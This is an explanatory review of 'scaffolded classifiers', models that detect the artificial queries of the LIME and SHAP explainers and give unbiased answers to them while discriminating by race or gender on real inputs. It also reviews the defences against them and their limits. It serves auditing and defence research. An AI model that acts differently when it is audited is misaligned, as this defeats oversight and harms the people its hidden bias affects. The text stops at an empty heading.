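# Defenses against models that recognize and deceive LIME and SHAP

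## How can a model tell that it is being explained, and what can it then hide?

LIME and SHAP are two widely used explainers, which are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Each scores how much the model's input features, such as age, income or number of prior offenses, contributed to a prediction. Neither needs the model's code or parameters, because both work by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. This suits an auditor, who examines the model from outside and may want to know whether a bank's credit model relies on gender or a court's risk score relies on race. Attributes like these, whose use a dishonest owner would want to hide, are called sensitive features.

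LIME and SHAP both take a real input, generate many altered copies of it, called perturbed samples, and record how the model's output changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest owner can exploit this procedure because the altered copies often look unlike any real record. A model can recognize them and give harmless answers while still discriminating in real cases. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compared the trick to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engine software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only while they ran. The countermeasures proposed since then depend on how the two explainers choose their samples and use the model's answers.

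### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. In one example, LIME revealed a problem that test accuracy alone did not. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one of its decisions gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

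LIME rests on the idea that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave almost linearly in the neighborhood of one case. To explain the output for an input $x$, it draws perturbed samples around $x$, obtains the model's output for each, gives each a weight that falls with its distance from $x$, and fits a simple linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimizes

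$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the model under examination, $z$ runs over the perturbed samples, $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$ (for a text, a list of which words are present), and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for example by limiting the number of features in it. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, with $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighborhood. Ribeiro and colleagues report that an explanation from 5,000 samples takes under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) of 1,000 trees. A single explanation may therefore send the model thousands of artificial inputs for one real one.

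For tabular data, the details of LIME's sampling matter a great deal. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default implementation step by step. LIME divides the range of each feature into bins, four by default, with boundaries at the quantiles of the training data. For every new sample, it picks one bin per feature uniformly at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. If the user switches binning off, as Slack and colleagues did, LIME instead adds random noise to each feature. Both versions vary each feature independently of the others.

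Garreau and von Luxburg also proved two properties of the default version, without its optional feature selection. Features that the model ignores receive a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The explanation is also linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two functions, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. Both results are reassuring when the model isn't designed to deceive, but the linearity also shows how a deceptive model can evade detection.

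### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different starting point for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members according to what each adds, averaged over all the orders in which the members could have joined. In SHAP the features are the members and the prediction is the earnings. The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule that says what the model "would output" if only the features in the set $S$ were known. With $M$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

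$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three particular properties. The most important here is local accuracy, which means that the scores plus a base value equal the model's output for the case. The other two are that absent features get no credit and that a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes the feature matter more.

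An exact calculation runs through every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, gets the same scores from a regression instead. It minimizes the same weighted sum of squares as LIME, drops the penalty $\Omega$, and replaces LIME's distance-based weight with

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

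where $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that marks which features keep their original values and $|z'|$ is the number kept. Samples that keep almost everything or almost nothing count most. With seven features, a sample that keeps one or six of them has ten times the weight of a sample that keeps three. For the two extremes, all features kept and none kept, the weight is infinite, which forces the scores to add up exactly.

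Most models cannot process an input with blanks in it, so Kernel SHAP has to put something in place of the features it treats as missing. It takes the replacements from background data, a set of records drawn from the training data or a summary of them. Lundberg and Lee defined the ideal value function as the model's expected output given the known features, and then approximated it by assuming that features are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the approximation as

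$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

that is, the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take theirs from a background record $x'$. Scores computed in this way are interventional Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values fill the gaps only with values that fit the known ones, and the two versions agree only if the features really are independent.

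### Why perturbed samples are easy to recognize

Features in real data are seldom independent. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a dataset with two features, the size of a house and its price, in which large houses cost more. When SHAP keeps the size of a large house and takes the price from the background data, it produces many large houses with low prices. An attacker can infer that such records are used only for explanation.

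Some invented numbers show how much depends on those records. Take a house of 300 square meters at 900,000 euros, and a single background record of 60 square meters at 150,000 euros. Two features have four subsets, so SHAP sends four inputs: the house, the background record, and two hybrids, a 300-square-meter house for 150,000 euros and a 60-square-meter one for 900,000. The score for size is

$$\phi_{\text{size}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{size})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{size, price})-v(\text{price})\bigr],$$

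and both brackets contain a hybrid. Suppose the model outputs 1 for large houses and 0 for small ones, whatever the price. Size then scores 1 and price scores 0, which is correct. Now suppose a different model gives the same outputs for the two realistic records but goes by price alone on the hybrids. Size now scores 0 and price scores 1. In both cases the scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the two realistic records, so local accuracy holds and raises no alarm. Two houses that nobody would ever put on the market have reversed the explanation.

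Realistic inputs lie in a region called the data manifold, and the hybrids are off-manifold. With more features, there are more relationships to break, and altered records become easy to distinguish from real ones. Slack and colleagues added LIME-style copies to a dataset of criminal defendants, then used principal component analysis to reduce the combined data to two dimensions while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Even in two dimensions, the copies were distributed very differently from the real defendants.

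### The scaffolded classifier

A scaffolded classifier exploits this difference. It combines a biased model $b$, which the owner wants to use on real people, with an unbiased model $\psi$, which ignores the sensitive feature, and a query detector $d$, which outputs 1 for inputs it takes to be real and 0 for inputs it takes to be an explainer's:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}b(x) & \text{if } d(x)=1\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } d(x)=0.\end{cases}$$

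Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) use the same formula in their paper on defenses, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, and specify the setting. The auditor can send inputs and receives only final decisions, not probabilities. The owner's side sees only the inputs and does not know when an audit is happening or which explainer the auditor uses.

LIME is linear, so its explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. The scaffolded classifier is the sum of $d\cdot b$ and $(1-d)\cdot\psi$. If the detector $d$ outputs 0 for every perturbed sample, $d\cdot b$ is zero at every point LIME samples, and only the explanation of the unbiased model $\psi$ remains. The owner can hide less from Kernel SHAP. The case being explained is a real input, so its output comes from the biased model $b$, and local accuracy requires the scores to account for that output.

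Both kinds of detector error hurt the model's owner. If the detector mistakes a perturbed sample for a real applicant, a biased answer enters the explanation. If it mistakes a real applicant for a perturbed sample, that applicant gets the unbiased decision, and the model fails to discriminate as its owner intended.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) groups this attack with other attacks on explanations, which alter the input slightly, tamper with the training or background data, or retune the weights of a neural network. Most of those other attacks require a neural network. The scaffolded classifier works with any type of model, which makes it relevant to the tabular data that lenders and courts use.

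### The experiments of 2020

Slack and colleagues tested their construction on three public datasets, and most later work on defenses has kept to the same three.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a risk score that courts in some US states use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organization ProPublica collected the data, which cover the criminal history, time in jail and demographic details of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The sensitive feature is race, and 51.4% of the defendants are African American. German Credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad customers. The sensitive feature is gender, and 69% of the applicants are men. Communities and Crime has 1,994 records, one for each US community. It combines census figures with police and crime statistics and labels each community by whether its violent crime rate is above the median. The sensitive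 feature is the white share of the population, which ranges from under 3% to over 99%.

Each biased model used only a sensitive feature. The COMPAS model labeled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else, and the German Credit model based its decisions on gender. The unbiased models relied on decoys, features with no connection to the sensitive one. Slack and colleagues added one or two artificial decoys to COMPAS and Communities and Crime. For German Credit, they used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They built each scaffolded classifier from 90% of the records and ran the explainers on the other 10%, about 617 defendants, 100 loan applicants and 199 communities.

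Both explainers correctly ranked the sensitive feature first when applied to the biased models alone. The table shows the results for the scaffolded classifiers. The last column gives the share of real test records on which the classifier built to deceive SHAP still gave the same answer as the biased model.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature lost first place: LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with the biased model (SHAP version) |
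|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |

LIME failed almost completely. After the attack, race ranked second or third on COMPAS about as often as any irrelevant feature. When the attack used two decoys, they took the top two places in nearly every case. The classifiers built against LIME agreed with the biased models on every real test record in all three datasets, so the owner gave up nothing by using them. Slack and colleagues report the coefficients for one COMPAS defendant. Before the attack, race had a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature had 0. Afterwards, race had 0 and the decoy had 0.42. The linearity argument would lead one to expect this complete shift of weight from race to the decoy.

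The results for SHAP are more mixed. Slack and colleagues attribute its greater resistance to local accuracy, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one stands out. This would also explain why two decoys worked less well than one. The researchers write in their introduction that neither explainer flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case, but in their own SHAP results for COMPAS with one decoy, race still ranked first in 16% of cases, or about 100 defendants. How well this deceives an auditor depends on how many explanations they examine. An auditor who reads a handful may well miss the bias, but one who tabulates all 617 would find race at the top far too often for a model that supposedly ignores it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja similarly observe that even a few failed deceptions would be enough to raise the alarm.

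The models tested were crude, and an explainer that misses one driven only by race has failed a very easy test. But the experiments don't show how well the attack works on a model that gives race a modest role among a dozen legitimate features, which is probably closer to what an auditor would meet in practice.

### How good the query detector has to be

Slack and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment with detectors of varying quality. They measured quality by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged inputs that are perturbed samples with the share of perturbed samples that are flagged. With a poor detector, the attack failed and both explainers ranked race as the most important feature. LIME's explanations changed little until the F1 score reached about 0.8, when the attack abruptly succeeded. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but its effect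 grew gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid the bias from SHAP completely.

LIME's failure probably looks abrupt partly because the experiment recorded only which feature ranked first. By the linearity argument, each perturbed sample that the detector catches shifts a little weight from race to the decoy, but the top-ranked feature changes only when the decoy overtakes race. An auditor who also looked at the size of the coefficients would have seen race's coefficient shrink well before it dropped from first place.

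Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results, with LIME failing sharply above an F1 score of about 0.75 and SHAP gradually getting worse from about 0.5. They largely used Slack and colleagues' published code, so the agreement shows that the result is reproducible more than it adds independent evidence. Carmichael and Scheirer ran the attack on all three datasets and reported the detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on real and on perturbed inputs. It was 0.99 against LIME on every dataset, and against SHAP it was 0.82 on COMPAS, 0.71 on German Credit and 0.85 on Communities and Crime. A SHAP sample keeps some of the original values, which presumably makes it harder to tell from a real record than a LIME sample, in which every feature changes.

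When the detector is weaker, the classifier departs from the biased model more often on real records, as the last column of the table shows. On Communities and Crime, the classifier built against SHAP did so on a quarter of them. The detector's error rate may have been higher still. If the decoy is a coin flip, as it was in the re-runs by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja and by Carmichael and Scheirer, the unbiased model agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, so disagreement on 25% of records would mean that the detector had mistaken about half of the real records for perturbed samples. The owner would then lose much of the discrimination that the scheme was meant to protect. This loss does not seem to be fixed, though. In the re-run by Carmichael and Scheirer, agreement on Communities and Crime was 97% with one decoy and 99% with two, while the figures for COMPAS (93% and 91%) and German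 Credit (83%) stayed close to the original ones.

### What does not help

Changing the explainer's ordinary settings did little to weaken the attack. Slack and colleagues changed LIME's distance measure and varied the width of its neighborhood from a fifth of the default to somewhat above it, and the attack worked as well as before. They designed the classifiers meant to deceive SHAP on the assumption that the background data would be 10 cluster centers, which are averages that stand in for groups of similar records. Explanations that used 5 or 15 centers were just as misleading, and those that used a background of zeros were even more misleading. Switching explainers had more effect. Classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP at all, while those built to deceive SHAP deceived LIME to varying degrees.

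An auditor also cannot rely on the standard scores for the quality of an explanation. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack on the same three datasets, with ten scaffolded classifiers in all, and wrote explanations by hand, some naming the sensitive feature and others a decoy. They then checked whether common quality scores rated the true explanation higher. Two of these scores use perturbation. They alter the features that an explanation calls important, or those it calls unimportant, and measure how far the model's output moves. One failed on three of the ten classifiers and the other on seven. This is unsurprising, because the altered inputs are also off-manifold, so the classifier handles them with its unbiased half. A third score, which Rawal and colleagues designed themselves, uses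 only real records and measures how well the named feature predicts the model's outputs on them. It rated the true explanation higher for all ten classifiers. A model that relies on one feature is the easiest possible case for such a check, but the contrast does show that the weakness lies in the artificial inputs.

### Where a defense can intervene

The attack works only if three conditions hold. The explainer's samples must differ detectably from real records, the explanation must depend on the model's answers to those samples, and nobody can notice that the model follows one rule for real inputs and another for artificial ones. A defense can target any of these conditions.

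An explainer can avoid detection by sending only records that could plausibly be real. The model's detector then can't tell them from real data, so the model gives its biased answers and the explanation reflects them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja create such records with a generator, a model trained to produce synthetic records that resemble a dataset, so that, for example, large houses have high prices. Other researchers keep the original method but limit how far, or in which directions, the samples can differ from real data.

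A defense can change the definition of the explanation so that a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs no longer counts. Conditional Shapley values partly do this, but they require estimating from data which values fit together. With SHAP, this approach is not clearly distinct from better sampling, because the value function is an average over the values that replace missing features, and changing how those values are chosen also changes the quantity that the scores measure. Such a defense can therefore also alter the explanations of models that were not built to deceive.

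A defense can also leave the explainer unchanged and test the model's outputs. Carmichael and Scheirer look for conditional anomalies, which are outputs that are unusual for their inputs even if each is ordinary on its own. A scaffolded classifier should produce many of these among the perturbed samples, because it classifies them by a different rule from the one it applies to similar real records. Of the five defenses against the attack that Baniecki and Biecek list, this is the only one that examines the outputs; the other four change what the explainer sends to the model. The difference matters to an auditor who suspects bad faith, because better samples can restore a correct explanation without revealing that anyone tried to falsify it.

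## Can realistic synthetic data make an explainer's queries unrecognizable?

Synthetic data are never perfect, so a defender who uses realistic samples to hide an explainer's queries from a detector needs to know how much difference from real data is tolerable. There is a statistical limit on how well any detector can distinguish the queries from real inputs, and it depends only on how much the two differ.

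### How close is close enough

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sources of inputs are. It is the largest gap, over every possible group of inputs, between how often one source produces a member of the group and how often the other does. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same input. A query detector in effect chooses one such group, namely the inputs it flags as artificial. If it wrongly flags a share $a$ of real inputs, and the two sources are a distance $D$ apart, then

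$$\text{share of queries caught}\;\le\; a+D.$$

Suppose $D=0.2$ and the owner accepts errors on 5% of real applicants, so $a=0.05$. The best possible detector then catches 25% of the queries, and the other 75% get the biased answers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same limit to software that detects AI-written essays. If the distance is 0.05 and the software wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, it can catch at most 6% of the AI-written ones.

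A detector this weak is nearly useless against LIME. By the linearity argument, if it catches a random quarter of the queries, race keeps about three quarters of its true coefficient and the decoy gets only a quarter. In a test with equal numbers of real and artificial inputs, the detector's F1 score would be about 0.38. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, the attack fooled LIME at an F1 score of about 0.8 and began to affect SHAP at about 0.45. The owner can catch more queries by flagging more inputs overall, but at $D=0.2$, catching 80% of the queries means flagging at least 60% of real applicants, who then escape the discrimination.

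The limit applies to a model that judges each input separately, such as the scaffolded classifier. A system that examined many inputs together would have a much easier task. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a longer observation can never make the best detector worse, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. At $D=0.2$, a standard inequality guarantees that 500 independent inputs, all from one source, are enough to identify the source with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of error. LIME sends thousands of queries about a single case, so an owner who logs incoming traffic could probably recognize an audit however good the generator is.

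$D$ can't be read directly off a dataset, but a detector with balanced accuracy $b$ shows that $D$ is at least $2b-1$. The balanced accuracies that Carmichael and Scheirer measured imply that the distance from real records is at least 0.98 for LIME's samples, while the lower bounds for SHAP's samples range from 0.42 to 0.70. A generator has to remove most of that distance to make the queries unrecognizable.

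### CTGAN-LIME

The first attempt came within months of the attack. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into synthetic records, and a discriminator scores how real each record looks. The discriminator does much the same job as the attacker's query detector, so the generator trains against a substitute for the detector it will later have to fool. They used CTGAN, a version for tables that handles categories and numerical columns whose distributions have several peaks.

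CTGAN-LIME explains a case in four steps:

1. It trains CTGAN on real records.
2. It asks the generator for new records, and along with the random numbers it supplies the categorical values of the case, such as the charge or the type of loan. This keeps the synthetic records near the case.
3. It discards every record that the discriminator scores below a threshold.
4. It sends the remaining records to the model and fits LIME's linear model to the answers.

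The conditioning in the second step carries a risk that Saito and colleagues do not discuss. If the generator followed the condition strictly and race were among the categories, every synthetic neighbor of an African American defendant would also be African American, and no linear model could measure the effect of race because race would never vary. Race ranked first on COMPAS nearly every time, so it must have varied in practice, either because the generator follows the condition loosely or because the condition did not include race.

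The experiments used the three familiar datasets and two kinds of attacker. One didn't know about the defense and trained the query detector on ordinary LIME samples. The other had the explainer's trained generator and trained the detector on its output. The table gives the percentage of explanations that ranked the sensitive feature first.

| Dataset | LIME, unaware attacker | CTGAN-LIME, unaware attacker | Same, with pruning | CTGAN-LIME, attacker has the generator | Same, with pruning |
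|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| German Credit | 0 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 16.8 | 28.8 |
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 6.2 |

On COMPAS, the defense works even against the informed attacker. On German Credit, it loses more than half of its effect once the attacker has the generator, though an auditor who read 100 explanations would still see gender ranked first in 17 to 29 of them. On Communities and Crime, the sensitive feature almost never ranks first.

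The results for Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, are different under a looser criterion. With pruning, the white share of the population was among the top ten features in 84% of explanations against the unaware attacker and 83% against the informed one, compared with 9% for plain LIME. But Saito and colleagues describe the informed attacker as having the generator and do not mention the discriminator. If the detector never saw pruned records in training, pruning would do worse than 83% against an attacker who had both the generator and the discriminator.

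The looser criterion, whether gender ranks in the top five, is less informative on German Credit. This version of the data has only nine features, so a random ranking would put gender in the top five 56% of the time. CTGAN-LIME without pruning put it there 62% of the time, slightly less than plain LIME's 66%. Differences of a few points also mean little. Against the unaware attacker, gender ranked first in 61.2% of explanations but in the top three in only 59.2%, which is impossible within one set of explanations, so the figures presumably come from separate runs.

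### Three more generators

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (preprint 2021, journal version 2022) compared three generators and built them into three explainers. Their study is the most informative test of this kind of defense because they also let the attacker choose from the same generators.

The first generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a record into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. To produce variations on a record, the method runs the reconstruction many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The results vary but stay similar to the original.

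The next generator is a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which covers the data with overlapping bell curves and draws new records from them at random. It can imitate the dataset as a whole but can't produce variations on a particular record.

The tree ensemble generates records with a forest of random decision trees. For each record, it follows a path from the root to a leaf of a randomly chosen tree and sets feature values that satisfy the conditions along the path. It then draws each remaining value independently from the real records in that leaf, on the assumption that the path has captured the dependencies between features. Another variant fills in the remaining values using other trees. The tree ensemble can generate records that resemble the whole dataset or records near a given case.

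In gLIME, the generator replaces the noise and produces complete records. The autoencoder generates records near the case, while the RBF network and the tree ensemble draw from the whole distribution and rely on LIME's distance weights to favor nearby records. In gSHAP, the generator only supplies the background data. SHAP still combines values from the case with values from a background record, but that record now resembles the case if the autoencoder or the local version of the tree ensemble generated it. For example, when SHAP replaces the price of a large house, it uses the price of another large house instead of an average one.

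### Attacker against defender: LIME

For each combination, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained a random forest to tell real records from the output of the attacker's generator, built a scaffolded classifier around it, and explained its predictions on the held-out tenth of the data. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the sensitive feature ranked first when the attack used one decoy. The datasets are in the order COMPAS / German Credit / Communities and Crime. On the diagonal, the attacker trained the random forest on samples from the same generator that the explainer uses.

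| Explainer samples from | Attacker trained on LIME noise | Attacker trained on autoencoder | Attacker trained on RBF network | Attacker trained on tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME noise (original) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 13 / 33 / 0 | 5 / 73 / 0 |
| Autoencoder | 68 / 0 / 5 | 49 / 0 / 26 | 1 / 0 / 39 | 14 / 0 / 40 |
| RBF network | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
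| Tree ensemble | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 / 0 |

With the tree ensemble, gLIME exposed the bias on COMPAS and German Credit in at least 92% of cases, whatever the attacker had prepared for. Using two decoys instead of one made no difference on COMPAS. With the RBF network, gLIME did just as well against the original attack, which expects LIME's noise, but failed completely against an attacker who also had an RBF network. Testing only against the original attack would have missed this weakness.

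The tree ensemble probably succeeds because of how it builds records. A path down a tree is a set of conditions that real records met together, and the values drawn at the leaf occur in the data, whereas values drawn from a bell curve may not. The detectors' mistakes support this. Detectors trained on LIME noise misjudged only 2% of real COMPAS defendants, compared with 21% for those trained on the RBF network and 46% for those trained on the tree ensemble, so the attacker could hardly tell the tree ensemble's records from real ones.

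The autoencoder did badly, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that they chose its parameters poorly. Detectors trained on its output misjudged only 2% of real defendants, the same as detectors trained on noise, so its records were evidently easy to recognize. They rate it as less robust than LIME's original sampling, which is true across all the attackers taken together. But much of that gap comes from attackers that were trained on a generator's output and then tested on noise. When the attacker was trained on the same kind of samples the explainer used, the autoencoder exposed the bias in 49% of COMPAS cases and LIME's original sampling in none.

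A generator can also fail by changing too little. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) says a sampler's output should follow the real distribution, stay near the case being explained, and be diverse enough to show how the model's answers change. These aims conflict. An autoencoder that reproduced an applicant's gender nearly every time would reveal little about how the model uses gender, even if no detector caught it. This might help explain why the autoencoder's German Credit row is all zeros, although detection could also produce them.

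### Why Communities and Crime resisted

On Communities and Crime, gLIME with the tree ensemble or the RBF network never ranked the white share of the population as the most important feature. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute this to rigid relationships among the features. For example, each community's white share, Asian share and so on must add up to one. A generator is unlikely to reproduce this constraint exactly, and a detector can learn to notice roughly when a record violates it.

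This is plausible, but it does not explain the whole pattern. The attacker trained on autoencoder output failed to recognize even LIME's crude noise on this dataset, and plain LIME exposed that attacker's bias 99% of the time. It would be odd if the same detector recognized every record from the tree ensemble. Realistic samples may also have obscured the bias in a separate way. When the white share is correlated with the other population shares and with income, a linear model can spread the importance among them or assign it to a close substitute, even if every output it is fitted to is biased. The CTGAN-LIME results fit this explanation, since the white share was usually in the top ten but rarely first, and it hardly mattered whether the attacker had the generator. Running the modified explainers on the biased model alone would distinguish the two explanations, but neither study reports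 that control for this dataset.

If the second explanation is right, part of the problem is asking which feature ranks first. When data is strongly correlated, an auditor would do better to look at the combined scores of features that can substitute for one another.

### Attacker against defender: SHAP

The SHAP results are less favorable to generators than the summary in the paper suggests. The cells have the same meaning as before.

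| Background data from | Attacker trained on original SHAP | Attacker trained on autoencoder | Attacker trained on RBF network | Attacker trained on tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centers (original) | 43 / 10 / 18 | 41 / 27 / 18 | 57 / 4 / 95 | 25 / 0 / 34 |
| Autoencoder | 45 / 19 / 12 | 21 / 25 / 16 | 9 / 8 / 17 | 21 / 5 / 27 |
| RBF network | 84 / 17 / 0 | 67 / 81 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
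| Tree ensemble, whole dataset | 93 / 28 / 24 | 84 / 75 / 5 | 63 / 0 / 94 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| Tree ensemble, near the case | 80 / 30 / 65 | 78 / 61 / 35 | 51 / 0 / 95 | 23 / 0 / 3 |

Against the original attack, the tree ensemble raised the detection rate on COMPAS from 43% to 93%. Against an attacker who also used a tree ensemble, the rate was 20%, lower than unmodified SHAP achieved against its own attacker. The same holds for the other two datasets. So for SHAP, the tree ensemble helped only when the attacker didn't anticipate it.

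Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trace the weakness to how SHAP uses the background data. gLIME sends complete synthetic records, but gSHAP still sends hybrids of the case and a synthetic record, which can be unrealistic if the two aren't close. They suggest keeping some of the case's values and generating the rest to fit, which would avoid combining two records, but they did not try it. Baniecki and Biecek also list a related defense that fills in the missing values with knockoffs, a kind of synthetic stand-in from statistics, and this changes what the Shapley values measure.

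### IME

IME, a method by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, without SHAP's regression. To score feature $i$, it puts the features in a random order $\pi$ and picks a random training record $w$. It then builds two hybrids. In both, the features that come before $i$ in the order take their values from the case $x$, and those that come after $i$ take theirs from $w$. The hybrids differ only in feature $i$, which has the case's value in one and the training record's value in the other. The difference between the model's two answers is one sample, and the score is the average of many:

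$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl[f\bigl(x_{\mathrm{Pre}\cup\{i\}},\,w_{\mathrm{rest}}\bigr)-f\bigl(x_{\mathrm{Pre}},\,w_{\mathrm{rest}\cup\{i\}}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{Pre}$ is the set of features before $i$, $\mathrm{rest}$ is the set after it, and each of the $m$ samples has its own order and training record. In gIME, the random training record gives way to a synthetic one generated near the case. The RBF network can't do this, so the test covers only the other two generators.

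| Record $w$ comes from | Attacker trained on original IME | Attacker trained on autoencoder | Attacker trained on tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (original) | 77 / 67 / 8 | 95 / 95 / 96 | 74 / 78 / 11 |
| Autoencoder | 51 / 25 / 28 | 46 / 28 / 17 | 48 / 26 / 34 |
| Tree ensemble | 77 / 60 / 0 | 88 / 88 / 86 | 75 / 64 / 0 |

Unmodified IME exposed the bias in about three quarters of COMPAS cases and two thirds of German Credit cases, even when the attacker had prepared for it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call it the most robust of the three methods and recommend it for sensitive uses. The tree ensemble did not make it more robust. Communities and Crime was again the exception, although the rate for unmodified IME rose from 8% to 57% there when the attacker used two decoys instead of one.

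Given the same background data, IME estimates the same interventional Shapley values as Kernel SHAP, so its greater resistance to deception must come from the inputs it sends to the model. In these experiments, SHAP took its replacement values from cluster centers, which may not correspond to any possible person, whereas IME took them from actual records. Some of IME's inputs are entirely real. When feature $i$ comes first in the order, one of the two hybrids is the training record, and when it comes last, the other is the case being explained. With seven features, each happens in one of seven samples on average. The detectors found IME's inputs harder to recognize. Those trained on IME's inputs misjudged 28% of real COMPAS defendants, compared with 20% for those trained on SHAP's. Replacing the cluster centers with real records might give SHAP users some of the same protection, but the experiments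 did not test this.

### A more cautious attacker

The query detector estimates the probability that an input is real. So far, the scaffolded classifier has used its biased model whenever that probability was at least 0.5, but an owner who fears exposure can raise this threshold. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated the COMPAS experiment with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of test cases in which race ranked first, and the second is the percentage of real defendants whom the classifier judged by race. All rows show matched attackers with one decoy.

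| Explainer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0 / 100 | 0 / 99 | 0 / 98 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 95 |
| gLIME, tree ensemble | 100 / 85 | 100 / 75 | 75 / 54 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 14 |
| SHAP | 39 / 88 | 28 / 85 | 22 / 80 | 19 / 76 | 13 / 71 |
| gSHAP, tree ensemble | 71 / 62 | 43 / 51 | 21 / 43 | 8 / 36 | 4 / 31 |
| IME | 98 / 89 | 92 / 82 | 77 / 72 | 52 / 63 | 25 / 52 |
| gIME, tree ensemble | 95 / 93 | 90 / 87 | 83 / 82 | 68 / 72 | 53 / 61 |

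Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that the improved methods stay robust enough to warn a regulator. That is fair for gIME, where the generator seems to help and race still ranked first in more than half of the cases at the strictest setting. But the conclusion doesn't hold for gLIME, because at a threshold of 0.6 race never ranked first in its explanations, while the classifier still judged 28% of defendants, about 170 people in the test set, by race alone.

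This is consistent with the limit on detectors, which allows a detector to catch most queries if it also flags many real inputs. The owner evades gLIME by mistaking 72% of real defendants for queries. Good sampling therefore limits discrimination more than it exposes it. The owner could discriminate against everyone undetected with ordinary LIME, but only against a minority with gLIME. As in the original experiments, the size of race's coefficient might still have exposed the owner.

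The figures also vary a good deal from run to run, so only large differences in these tables deserve much weight. The 0.5 column repeats the matched pairs from the earlier test, yet the figure for gLIME with the tree ensemble fell from 100% to 75%, for unmodified SHAP from 43% to 22%, and for gLIME with the autoencoder from 49% to 9%. The IME figures were more stable.

### What the generators cost

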